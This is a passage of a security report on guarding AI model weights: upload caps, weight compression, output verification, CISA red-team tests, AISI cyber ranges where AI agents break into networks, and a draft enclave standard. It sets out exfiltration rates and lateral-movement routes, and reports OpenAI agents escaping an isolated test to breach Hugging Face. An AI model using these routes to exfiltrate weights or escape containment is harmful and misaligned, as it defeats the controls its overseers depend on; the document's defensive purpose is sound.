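A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). Target's intruders moved 11 GB in about 14 days, and at that rate 2 TB would take about seven years. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Compressing them by a factor of 16 would leave 125 GB, which would take 159 days to move, and a factor of 100 would leave 20 GB, which would take about 25 days.

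But nothing forced Target's intruders to send data out so slowly. Colonial Pipeline's intruders took nearly 100 GB in two hours, and at that rate, stealing the full 2 TB would take less than two days.

To prevent this, the laboratory can decide how long a theft should take and calculate the cap from that. The last column of the table assumes one year.

| Size of the copy | Time at Target's rate | Time at Colonial's rate | Cap that makes theft take a year |
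|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GB, uncompressed | About 7 years | 40 hours | 5.5 GB a day |
| 125 GB, compressed 16 times | 159 days | 2.5 hours | 0.34 GB a day |
| 20 GB, compressed 100 times | 25 days | 24 minutes | 0.055 GB a day |

A cap of 5.5 GB a day allows an average of about half a megabit per second. At 0.34 GB a day, the average would be slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

The cap has to cover all outbound data, because small amounts add up. A commenter on *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the LessWrong copy of a 2024 proposal for such caps, imagined 128 bytes of a 0.64 TB model leaking in every user session. The theft would take more than 40 years at ten million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion.

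### The chance of escaping detection

A slower theft also gives the laboratory more time to discover it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, describe this with a simple model of an intruder who already controls a server that answers users' questions. The number of days he needs is

T = (M × c) / D

where M is the original size of the weights, c is the compression factor and D is the amount of outbound data he can use each day. Brown and colleagues describe c as the reduction in size. But their formula multiplies by it, so it has to mean compressed size divided by original size, for example 1/16 for weights compressed 16 times. If p is the chance of discovery on any one day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1−p)^T.

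Their example is a model similar to GPT-4, with 3.6 TB of weights, on a service that sends its users only text. They estimate D from how much text each user receives, how many accounts the thief could control without being noticed, and how much of that traffic he could use to carry the weights. With their upper estimates, D is about 0.6 GB a day, slightly less than Target's intruders averaged. Sending the uncompressed weights would then take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the daily chance of discovery is one in a thousand, the thief would succeed about once in 400 attempts. If he compresses the weights by a factor of 32, he would need 188 days and succeed 83 percent of the time.

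Better monitoring also greatly reduces the chance that a theft succeeds. With a 1 percent daily chance of discovery, the same compressed theft would succeed only about 15 percent of the time. A cap on outbound data is not enough by itself. By the same formula, if the cap stretches a theft to a full year, the thief still has a 69 percent chance of success when the laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing him each day. At 1 percent a day, his chance falls below 3 percent.

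These percentages are illustrations, because nobody knows the real value of p. Brown and colleagues also keep p constant, although a thief who moves more data is probably easier to notice. They don't account for the computing work of compressing the weights, which the thief would have to do on the laboratory's own machines, where staff might detect it.

### How far the weights can be compressed

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by a factor of two to four. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to work immediately and run efficiently. A thief can compress the weights more, since he can repair the damage later with further training on his own computers. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows.

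Their claim of 16-fold compression comes from a test on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced each parameter from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold. To repair the damage, they then trained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent as much text as its developer had used. The repaired model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent before compression. A model with random weights and the same training scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give, so the compressed copy must have kept most of what the original had learned. However, it was noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text, so the MMLU score probably understates the damage.

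The results were worse for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. Its score on the same test fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, even though it was compressed less, to about 1.5 bits per parameter. But it had received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment does not show that larger models are harder to compress.

Brown and colleagues think larger models are easier to compress. They base this, and their highest compression figures, mainly on the average error between the original and compressed weights. For Llama-3-70B, this error stayed low even at 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold compression, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. A low average error can hide damage to the weights that matter most. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a 2024 workshop version of the work by Brown and Mazeika,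 claimed only "up to" 16-fold compression.

A laboratory should therefore plan for at least 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as possible but unproven. Unlike outsiders, it can also find out how far its own model can be compressed, by compressing a copy inside the enclave and testing how well it still works. It should express the result in bits per parameter, because the compression ratio depends on how the model was originally stored. For example, a trillion-parameter model compressed to one bit per parameter takes up 125 GB, even if that is only eight times smaller than an original stored at one byte per parameter.

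Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress by adding a penalty during training. The compressed size rose by only 3 to 10 percent, which would add a few weeks at most to a theft that takes a year.

### Enforcing the cap in hardware

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a hardware-enforced cap on the data leaving each weight enclave. The cap is meant to work even if an attempted theft goes undetected. The draft sets no number because the right limit depends on the model's size and on how long the laboratory wants to resist theft. Its main stated assumption is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the laboratory needs other controls.

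Enforcement in hardware matters because an intruder with administrator rights can change a setting, as the attackers at the Polish energy sites could on the devices that enforced segmentation there. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests using outbound cables that physically cannot carry more than a limited rate of data. It also suggests splitting the optical signal so that several independent devices can count the data, with some built from different hardware in case one type has a backdoor. The incoming connection can stay fast, ideally on one-way cables.

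Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, is not a security specialist. He saw about a 25 percent chance that such limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to defeat the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60 percent to the weaker claim that limiting uploads and compressing outputs would be a useful line of defence.

A cap at this level would burden staff. If 10,000 machines in an enclave each sent out one kilobyte of performance data a minute, the total would be 14.4 GB a day, well above even the looser cap of 5.5 GB. The enclave would have to summarise its logs before sending them. An interpretability researcher exporting a 1 GB table of results would wait about three days under the 0.34 GB cap, even if nobody else used the connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. For a reasoning model, this could mean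 removing the intermediate reasoning from each answer.

The 5.5 GB cap would most hinder training one model across several sites. The sites have to exchange updates that, without compression, are about as large as the model, so sending one full set for the trillion-parameter model would take about a year. Under the draft, larger transfers would go on encrypted physical media instead, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. They mention daily exchanges of disks as a speculative possibility.

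### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

Outbound data is much harder to cap for a public chat service than for a training run. A Redwood Research post cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. The post assumes that a tenth of them came from GPT-4. At six bytes a word, GPT-4's output would be 60 GB a day, about eleven times the looser cap for a 2 TB model and more than 170 times the stricter one. Usage and the size of the largest models have presumably both grown since then.

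The laboratory could compress the text before it leaves. In Redwood Research's proposal, the strong model runs in an inner data centre, and a weaker model, whose theft the laboratory could tolerate, runs in both the inner data centre and an outer one. The weaker model predicts each next token of an answer. The inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer one reconstructs the full answer for the user. Words that the weaker model can easily predict add almost no data to what is sent.

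The post estimates the effect for a hypothetical future model that has 100 TB of weights and writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. But in the post's own small experiment, compression reached somewhat less than one bit per token. At one bit, the books would be as large as the weights, and a thief who could use all of that traffic could take the whole model.

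Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far compression can go with newer models. Ordinary file compression reduces most text to about a third of its size, and earlier methods using a language model reduce it to about a tenth. Rinberg and colleagues roughly halved that by adapting the language model to particular subjects. When they had a model rewrite its answers more briefly before compression, the result was 3 to 4 percent of the original size, and they found no loss of quality on a mathematics test and a coding test. At 3 percent, GPT-4's estimated 60 GB a day would shrink to about 2 GB, which fits under the looser cap but not the stricter one.

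In the most extreme method, the strong model sends no text. A small model outside writes an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model returns ten bits. The small model then revises its answer. With this method, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only the strong model had solved before on the easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on the harder tests.

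The small model could make much of that improvement without the strong model. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 19 percent of such problems on a test of school mathematics, compared with 23 percent with the strong model's help. On a set of competition problems, it did better alone. The 72 percent figure also comes from only 12 problems. The ten-bit method therefore cannot yet replace sending answers, but rewriting and compression look practical if the laboratory accepts extra computation and somewhat shorter replies.

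Brown and colleagues also suggest that a laboratory generate images and speech on other servers, so that the connection from the servers holding the language model's weights carries only text. In their example, a service that sends each user one image a day as well as text gives a thief about 50 times as much traffic to use. The thief could then extract the uncompressed weights in about four months, or a copy compressed to 1/32 of the size in less than four days.

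### Checking that outputs match the model

Where traffic remains too large for a strict cap, the laboratory can check its contents. In an early proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen suggested having a language model flag improbable text, but a capable thief could still produce text that looks natural. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed a stricter check, which tests whether the laboratory's model would have written a given answer to a given question.

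A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one with the help of a random number. A computer produces its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Someone who has the same model, question, settings and seed should therefore get nearly the same answer. The check works as follows:

1. The service records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records.
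3. It runs the model again over each recorded answer and compares every token with what the model should have chosen.
4. Security staff investigate answers with too many unlikely tokens.

The match is not perfect because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for only about 2 percent of tokens. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can vary only those tokens.

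Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 questions from real users. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity without being flagged. This would make a theft take at least 200 times as long, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days if it would otherwise take one. The calculation counts every token the checker would accept, so a real thief would probably get less data out. But the tests used ordinary questions, and a thief could look for ones that leave the model more freedom in choosing tokens.

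The paper is less clear about false alarms, giving the rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. A rate below 1 percent could mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens in a 500-token answer, while 0.01 percent would mean one in every twenty such answers. A laboratory would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before deciding how to respond to alarms.

Checking an answer takes less hardware time than generating it because the verification server can process the whole answer at once. Hardware is typically three to five times less efficient when it generates tokens one at a time. The laboratory can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the laboratory checks the sample after the messages have left, so it still needs a cap on outbound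 data to ensure that only a small part of the model can leave before staff respond. It could instead hold back each answer until it passes the check, which would cost more and delay users.

The method also depends on protections that an intruder would attack. Nobody must be able to alter the records, choose the seeds or predict which answers the verification server will check. That server must not be compromised, and it holds another copy of the weights. As with parallel builds, the comparison is useful only if the two servers have separate administrators and build systems. The verification server's outbound connection can be extremely slow because it only has to carry verdicts.

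### Thefts that a cap does not stop

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A pocket-sized drive can hold the full 2 TB, and the 125 GB copy fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Sending large transfers on physical media also creates disks that someone could steal, so these disks need the same precautions as backups of the weights. Redwood Research suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch each other. It considers forcing thieves to use physical methods a big win, because they must then send or recruit someone on site.

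An intruder could also leave the weights in place, run the model there, and send out only the answers he wants, which would easily fit under the cap. He could also collect many answers and use them to train a model of his own, a technique called distillation. Even the stricter cap of 0.34 GB a day allows about 57 million words, or some 20 billion a year. Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way usually perform much worse than the original, but they may be good enough for some purposes. Limits on individual accounts and checks for unusual patterns of questions suit this threat better than a cap on the whole enclave.

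The cap does little to stop an intruder who wants the research ideas behind a model. The code for a new training method might be only a few megabytes, which would pass through the stricter cap in minutes. To guard against this kind of theft, a laboratory has to restrict who can read the code and attend research meetings.

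## Tests of internal boundaries by human teams and AI agents

Nobody can work out from published breaches how often segmentation works, because a boundary that holds rarely makes the news. Suppose intruders get into the office networks of 1,000 companies, try to reach a protected segment at each, and succeed at 50. Someone who reads only about those 50 will conclude that segmentation always fails, although it held in 95 percent of cases. Thefts that nobody notices also go unreported, which biases the record in the other direction.

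Tests supply part of the missing evidence, because the testers record the result whether or not the boundary holds. Verizon's consultants ran such tests at Target, but only after the theft. CISA runs longer tests with a red team, a group that imitates real intruders with the organisation's permission. Its published accounts include two tests of critical-infrastructure organisations and one of a federal agency.

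These three are not a random sample, because the critical-infrastructure organisations asked for their tests and CISA chose which accounts to publish. The closest thing to a rate is a remark in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) that gaining access to Active Directory is "not unusual" in most of its red team's engagements.

### Two tests of critical infrastructure

CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 at a large organisation with sites across the United States. The organisation regularly hired its own testers. CISA's team found no easy way in among more than three million internet addresses, so it emailed seven employees and chatted with some of them until they accepted an invitation to a virtual meeting. Two of the employees ran a file from the meeting page. A second round of emails gave the team access to the computer of an ordinary user who also had administrator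 rights on a document-sharing server.

That server stored login tickets, which are temporary proofs of identity, for everyone who connected to it. The team tricked a domain controller into connecting, captured its ticket and used it to copy the password data of the most powerful accounts. The team could then forge logins using one built-in account's password, which nobody had changed for more than ten years.

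The organisation had divided its network both by site and within sites, but shared management systems crossed the boundaries. Firewalls let a central software-distribution server open file-sharing connections to similar servers at every other site, so the team used that server to move between sites. One site had a public and a private part, and only domain controllers could communicate between the two, so the team crossed through them.

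The team tried to reach two specialised servers. It gave itself extra rights in the system that manages employees' devices and used them to take over three workstations that connected to the servers. One workstation had an open connection to a jump host in front of the first server, and the team had planned how to use it but ran out of time. A multifactor authentication prompt stopped the team at the second server, though CISA thinks the team could still have reached anything the workstations' users could reach, by reusing connections the users had already authenticated. The team therefore reached neither server during the test, but perhaps would have with a little more time. CISA nevertheless lists the boundary around the servers among the organisation's strengths, because the servers were in separate networks and their administrators' workstations had local firewalls.

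Nobody noticed the team during this phase. It then took 13 conspicuous actions to provoke a reaction. Ten drew no response, including the creation of a new domain administrator account and the transfer of 1 GB of mock sensitive data out of the network. The other three drew limited responses: staff isolated a computer that was collecting directory information, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four users reported fake ransomware.

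The test published in 2024 also lasted about three months. The team first emailed files to an employee, but a security product it did not know about blocked them. It then found a web shell, a hidden page for running commands, on an unpatched web server. An outside researcher had apparently left it during an earlier security test. A laboratory that invites people to attack its network should therefore check for anything they leave behind.

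The web server gave the team read access to a file share with the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. The team found 61 private login keys there, including keys to two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. Within a week it had moved to several Linux servers, and after about two weeks it controlled a Windows domain controller. It also took over a server that configures other machines automatically. A single key on that server opened six sensitive systems, each in a separate address range, so the separation did little to protect them.

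The team found no path to the network that held the organisation's control devices. It did get into a database that collects readings from those devices, so it could have falsified data that managers used for decisions. It also opened an operator's monitoring screen with a password from a user's folder. The team had taken over workstations that administrators use on several sensitive networks, hoping that someone would carry one into another network. It watched them for several weeks, but as far as it knows, none connected from another network. CISA does not say whether no path existed or the team missed one.

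The defenders did better in this test, although CISA told them about the web shell. They declared an incident a week after taking the site offline, and over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. They also noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusual durations. But to shut the team out of the server involved, they would have had to switch it off and interrupt hundreds of systems. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would watch without blocking, so the later part of the test shows less about what intruders can do in a defended network. The defenders missed most of the team's activity in the Windows network.

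The team again tried to send out 1 GB of mock data. A web proxy, a server that relays traffic to the internet, probably blocked the first attempt. The team then split the data into 100 MB blocks and sent all of it out. Staff cut off the destination and the infected machine a few hours later. Because an intruder can split data this way, limiting the size of each transfer does not replace limiting the total.

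### Missing logins at a federal agency

In 2023, CISA tested a large federal agency's security without warning its defenders. CISA's team exploited an unpatched web server and took over a whole group of servers running the Solaris operating system. Some of these servers had no internet access, so the team relayed its traffic through others that did. It kept this access for months but could not enter the agency's Windows network because it had no valid login there.

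The two networks were connected, and after the team had obtained Windows credentials in another way, it showed that it could move between them unnoticed. Until then, the lack of a login had stopped it, which supports giving a weight enclave its own accounts. This support is limited because several Windows service accounts had weak passwords, and CISA thinks an attacker could probably have got in by guessing passwords for long enough.

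The team got its Windows credentials by emailing employees and then finding a password file that a former employee had left on an open network share. Two accounts in the file had wide administrator rights and passwords more than eight years old. The agency kept some types of administrator on separate jump hosts, but server administrators and domain administrators occasionally shared one. The team waited on a shared jump host for a domain administrator to log in, then stole the session and took over the domain. The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection, so control of the domain was enough to reach them.

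From there the team used the agency's trust relationships with other organisations. It obtained a login at the first partner but could not use it to move into that partner's network. The same login led it to a second partner, where it took over a machine. CISA notes that regular tests rarely cover such routes, because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements hinder testing. An AI laboratory that shares accounts or connections with a cloud company should get permission to test them before it signs the contract, while it still has bargaining power.

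The agency's staff did not notice the team during this phase, which lasted about five months, even when a faulty program sent 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon. That is more than a day's allowance under the looser outbound cap calculated for a 2 TB model.

### AI agents on networks with a planted route

Red-team tests take months, so organisations cannot repeat them often. AI agents, models that can run programs and act on the results, can attack the same network many times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, so an agent has to move between machines and collect logins on the way.

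| Simulated network | Model | Reported | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
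| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. That difference could easily be chance, but the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

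Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April the model got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is not evidence of how skilled it is with control equipment.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI describes the simulated networks as small. It gave the agents access to them at the start and arranged the weaknesses into a chain, so a route to the goal always existed. These results show that an agent can follow a long route through a weak network, but not whether it could cross a boundary that someone had tried to secure. The lack of defenders matters less than it might seem, because in two of CISA's three tests the real defenders noticed nothing until the team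 tried to attract attention.

### A hardened network without a planted route

Zero Energy resembles an AI laboratory more closely. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the company has three separate Active Directory forests, for its offices, its management systems and its research. A forest is a complete Active Directory installation with its own administrators. The network also has a dedicated administrator workstation, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software.

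The agents started on a machine with network access but no login. They had to obtain the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account, a scrambled form of the password that would let them control the domain's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had not expected any public model to solve it in 2026.

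A mistake in the router's settings let the agents fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could contact protected services and domain controllers without first taking over an outer machine. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a working network boundary would have stopped the agents. It is more informative about separate accounts, because the agents had no login but could reach the domain controllers, and still gained control of a research forest with its own administrators. If a laboratory gives its enclave a separate identity system but leaves the enclave's domain controllers reachable from the office network, it should not expect the separation to hold.

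Other conditions favoured the agents. AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects logins in memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked the security updates issued since September, and there was no security team. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and thinks larger budgets or a human guide could improve on it.

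*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a more reassuring conclusion about one of the same models. It gave the model a perfect score for simulated network attacks but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the router mistake may have made Zero Energy easier than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent on Irregular's simulated network attacks but never solved Zero Energy, so a high score on one simulated network does not predict success on another.

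Irregular also tested evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. If those tasks resemble real networks, agents have recently improved much more at finding a way through than at staying hidden. According to Diario TI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review Zero Energy's design, expects such attacks to be detectable, though this helps only if defenders react in time. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

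### Less time to notice an intruder

Faster lateral movement gives defenders less time to catch an intruder before he reaches the weights. The Ukrainian grid companies apparently had more than six months but did not use them. CISA's team needed about two weeks to take over a domain controller in the test published in 2024. Zero Energy is smaller than a real organisation's network, so its times are not directly comparable, but its median of 15.4 hours suggests that defenders may soon have only hours to catch an intruder.

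If an alert appears at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the security team looks at it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, enough for four consecutive median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Having a person on call at night would help, but some events, such as unexpected outbound transfers, need an automatic response. The enclave should also immediately disconnect any ordinary workstation that requests everyone's password data from a domain controller, as CISA's team did in its test.

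Automatic responses are also less likely to fail through neglect. In the test published in 2024, the organisation had an alert for new domain administrators, but someone had disabled it. When the security product blocked CISA's emailed files, it raised an alert that nobody read.

### More attempts for the same money

Cheap agents also let an intruder try more routes. RAND's second security level assumes an attacker with $10,000, enough for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. If each run independently had a 5 percent chance of finding a way into an enclave, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 60 succeeded. In practice, a model probably repeats many of its ideas across runs, so the chance would be lower.

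Each attempt also gives the defenders a chance to notice the intruder. If they detect 10 percent of the runs and shut him out at the first detection, his chance of getting in unnoticed falls from 95 percent to about 31 percent. If they detect half of the runs, it falls below 5 percent. AISI's ranges could not measure this effect because alerts had no consequences there. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that a laboratory gains a lot by responding to every failed attempt, including those that look harmless.

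An intruder who wants to use a leading commercial model still has to get past its safeguards and its developer's monitoring. Those controls do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model (one with published weights) on their own computers. In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models were closer to the leading ones on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It warned that the smaller gap did not predict whether they would match the leading models' more recent jumps. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will have capabilities like those seen in Zero Energy.

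### Connections that do not exist

An agent cannot send data over a connection that does not exist, however fast it works or however much money is spent on it. The closest real example is the control network that CISA's team never reached, even with control of the Windows domain and several neighbouring subnets. No published AISI result tests AI agents against such a boundary. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower a route always existed, and in Zero Energy the router mistake compromised the boundary. AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version and to start some runs outside the network, which should come closer to such a test.

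Cheaper attacks make removing a connection more attractive than guarding it. A guarded connection depends on software without exploitable flaws, correct settings and people who respond to alerts, and agents can probe all of these repeatedly. A laboratory that removes the connection no longer depends on them to protect it. But an organisation can easily be wrong about what is connected. AISI built Zero Energy with a specialist security company, had the NCSC review its architecture, and still missed the error in the router. An agent that tries thousands of addresses overnight is more likely than a person to find a forgotten route, such as the private mobile network in Poland.

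People can also connect networks by carrying a device across the boundary, as CISA's team hoped the administrators would. Workstations for a weight enclave should therefore never leave it or join another network, even for repairs.

An enclave's boundary must also contain agents running inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI has admitted the breach. After this and similar incidents, the NCSC warned that detecting them afterwards would not be enough. Machines that hold weights often run the same kind of agent, which starts inside the boundary and only needs to find a way out. A laboratory should remove unnecessary outgoing connections as carefully as incoming ones.

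### Using agents to test an enclave

A laboratory can use the same agents as testers. It should let them attack a copy of the enclave, with the same firewalls, accounts and management tools but with random numbers in place of the weights. The copy must itself be physically isolated, so that an agent that escapes does not reach the real enclave or the internet. The file of random numbers should be as large as the real weights, so that the test also covers getting a stolen file out.

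At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 50 runs would total $8,400, which is little for a company that spends millions on training. If all 50 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to the same model, starting point and budget, so the laboratory should also run the agents from the starting points suggested for human testers, such as a contractor's login.

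The laboratory should also hide a known weakness in some copies. If the agents do not find it, their failure in the other copies is poor evidence that the boundary works. The planted weakness gives the security team something to detect, and the laboratory can measure how long the team takes to cut the agents off.

The results will go out of date quickly. A company that had tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, would have seen every attack fail. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, succeeded in every completed run. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A laboratory should repeat the test on its weight enclave with each new leading model, and should test with its own models before giving them to anyone outside the company.

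The laboratory still needs people to test the parts of the boundary that depend on other people, even if it also uses AI agents. CISA's team got in by chatting with employees, and it waited weeks for someone to carry a workstation into another network. AISI's simulated networks have no real users to deceive. A human team can also ask a contractor for a favour or walk into a data centre behind an employee.

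## A draft weight-enclave standard checked against the attack routes

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has written a draft standard for weight enclaves. The group wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, still give that version number after an update on 4 June. They thank senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, among others, but state that this does not imply endorsement of the whole draft.

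The draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and adds them to a US government catalogue of security controls. Later versions should build on a stricter Defense Department baseline. Ordinary controls in the catalogue and the baseline may therefore fill some of the draft's gaps.

### Two boundaries around the weights

The outer boundary encloses what Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network, where a laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The weight enclaves are inside it.

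The SL5 Network can include data centres and offices in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The air gap depends partly on this encryption because the cables between cities run outside the laboratory's buildings.

The draft requires each enclave to be in one building and bans direct network connections between enclaves. The hardware cap limits each enclave's outbound data, and larger transfers use encrypted disks. Enclave machines run only programs that the laboratory has tested and signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results at once.

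The AI chips have to protect the weights even from the servers that contain them. Data must arrive encrypted and only the chip can decrypt it, so an intruder with full control of a server still could not read the weights. Current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation depends on the server's main processor, and chip makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

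The draft standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. At least one of them must be a custodian, the most thoroughly vetted of five staff levels. Every computer with access to the SL5 Network must be in a guarded room shielded against radio signals. At least two authorised people must be in the room at all times, and a custodian must continuously escort anyone who is not a custodian.

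Nothing in the SL5 Network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a laboratory whose models do much of its research, and they expect such internal use to become worth more than selling access. A laboratory that also wanted to sell access to the same model would need a second copy of the weights outside the network or a connection into it, and either would undo much of the protection.

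### The draft against six routes

The table assumes that a laboratory has implemented the whole draft, which none is known to have done.

| Route | Control in the draft | Where it stops the intruder | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor access (Target) | No outside connections; custodians escort visiting engineers | Before login, because a stolen vendor password has nothing to connect to | A dishonest engineer whose escort does not understand the work |
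| Remote sessions (Ukraine) | Access only from guarded rooms; no interactive coding in enclaves | Before login; on an internal workstation, at the lack of a command line in the enclave | Misuse of approved programs; flaws in long-distance links |
| Shared identity (Maersk, SolarWinds) | Air gap; two approvals for operations on weights | At the outer boundary, which office credentials and forged tokens cannot cross | No explicit rule that enclaves need their own identity system |
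| Tampered software (SolarWinds) | Testing and signing; outbound cap; air gap | Perhaps at testing; otherwise when the program tries to send data out | Code altered before signing; sabotage that sends nothing out |
| Outside dependence (Colonial) | Air gap, which forces the network to run without office systems | At the outer boundary, so ransomware in the office does not stop work | Shared power and cooling; broken links between sites |
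| Stray copies (LastPass, Microsoft) | Chips that keep weights encrypted outside their own memory; encrypted disks | When the thief tries to read the copy | Old copies; stolen keys; models that the laboratory did not class as sensitive |

The air gap is the main defense in the first three rows. The refrigeration contractor's password, the Ukrainian employees' VPN logins and a forged SolarWinds token would not give an intruder a way to connect. An intruder would need a recruited employee, a tampered device or an infected file to get in. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes digital access to air-gapped networks in a list of attacks, so the gap should not be treated as absolute.

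Infected files are a constant problem because researchers need papers, web text and software from outside. Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software there screens it for malicious content, including text written to manipulate an AI model, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues write that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so staging may catch an attack, but the laboratory can't rely on it to do so.

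If an intruder gets into the SL5 Network, keeping them out of an enclave may depend on how accounts are set up. The draft requires AI chips to prove their identity to each other, but it has no rule on whether an administrator's account in the surrounding network may also work in an enclave. If the same account works in both, stealing it could open much of the enclave, as at Maersk. Requiring two approvals would still protect the operations on the laboratory's list, but an administrator can usually do harm in ways that nobody thought to list. A laboratory should add a rule requiring separate accounts.

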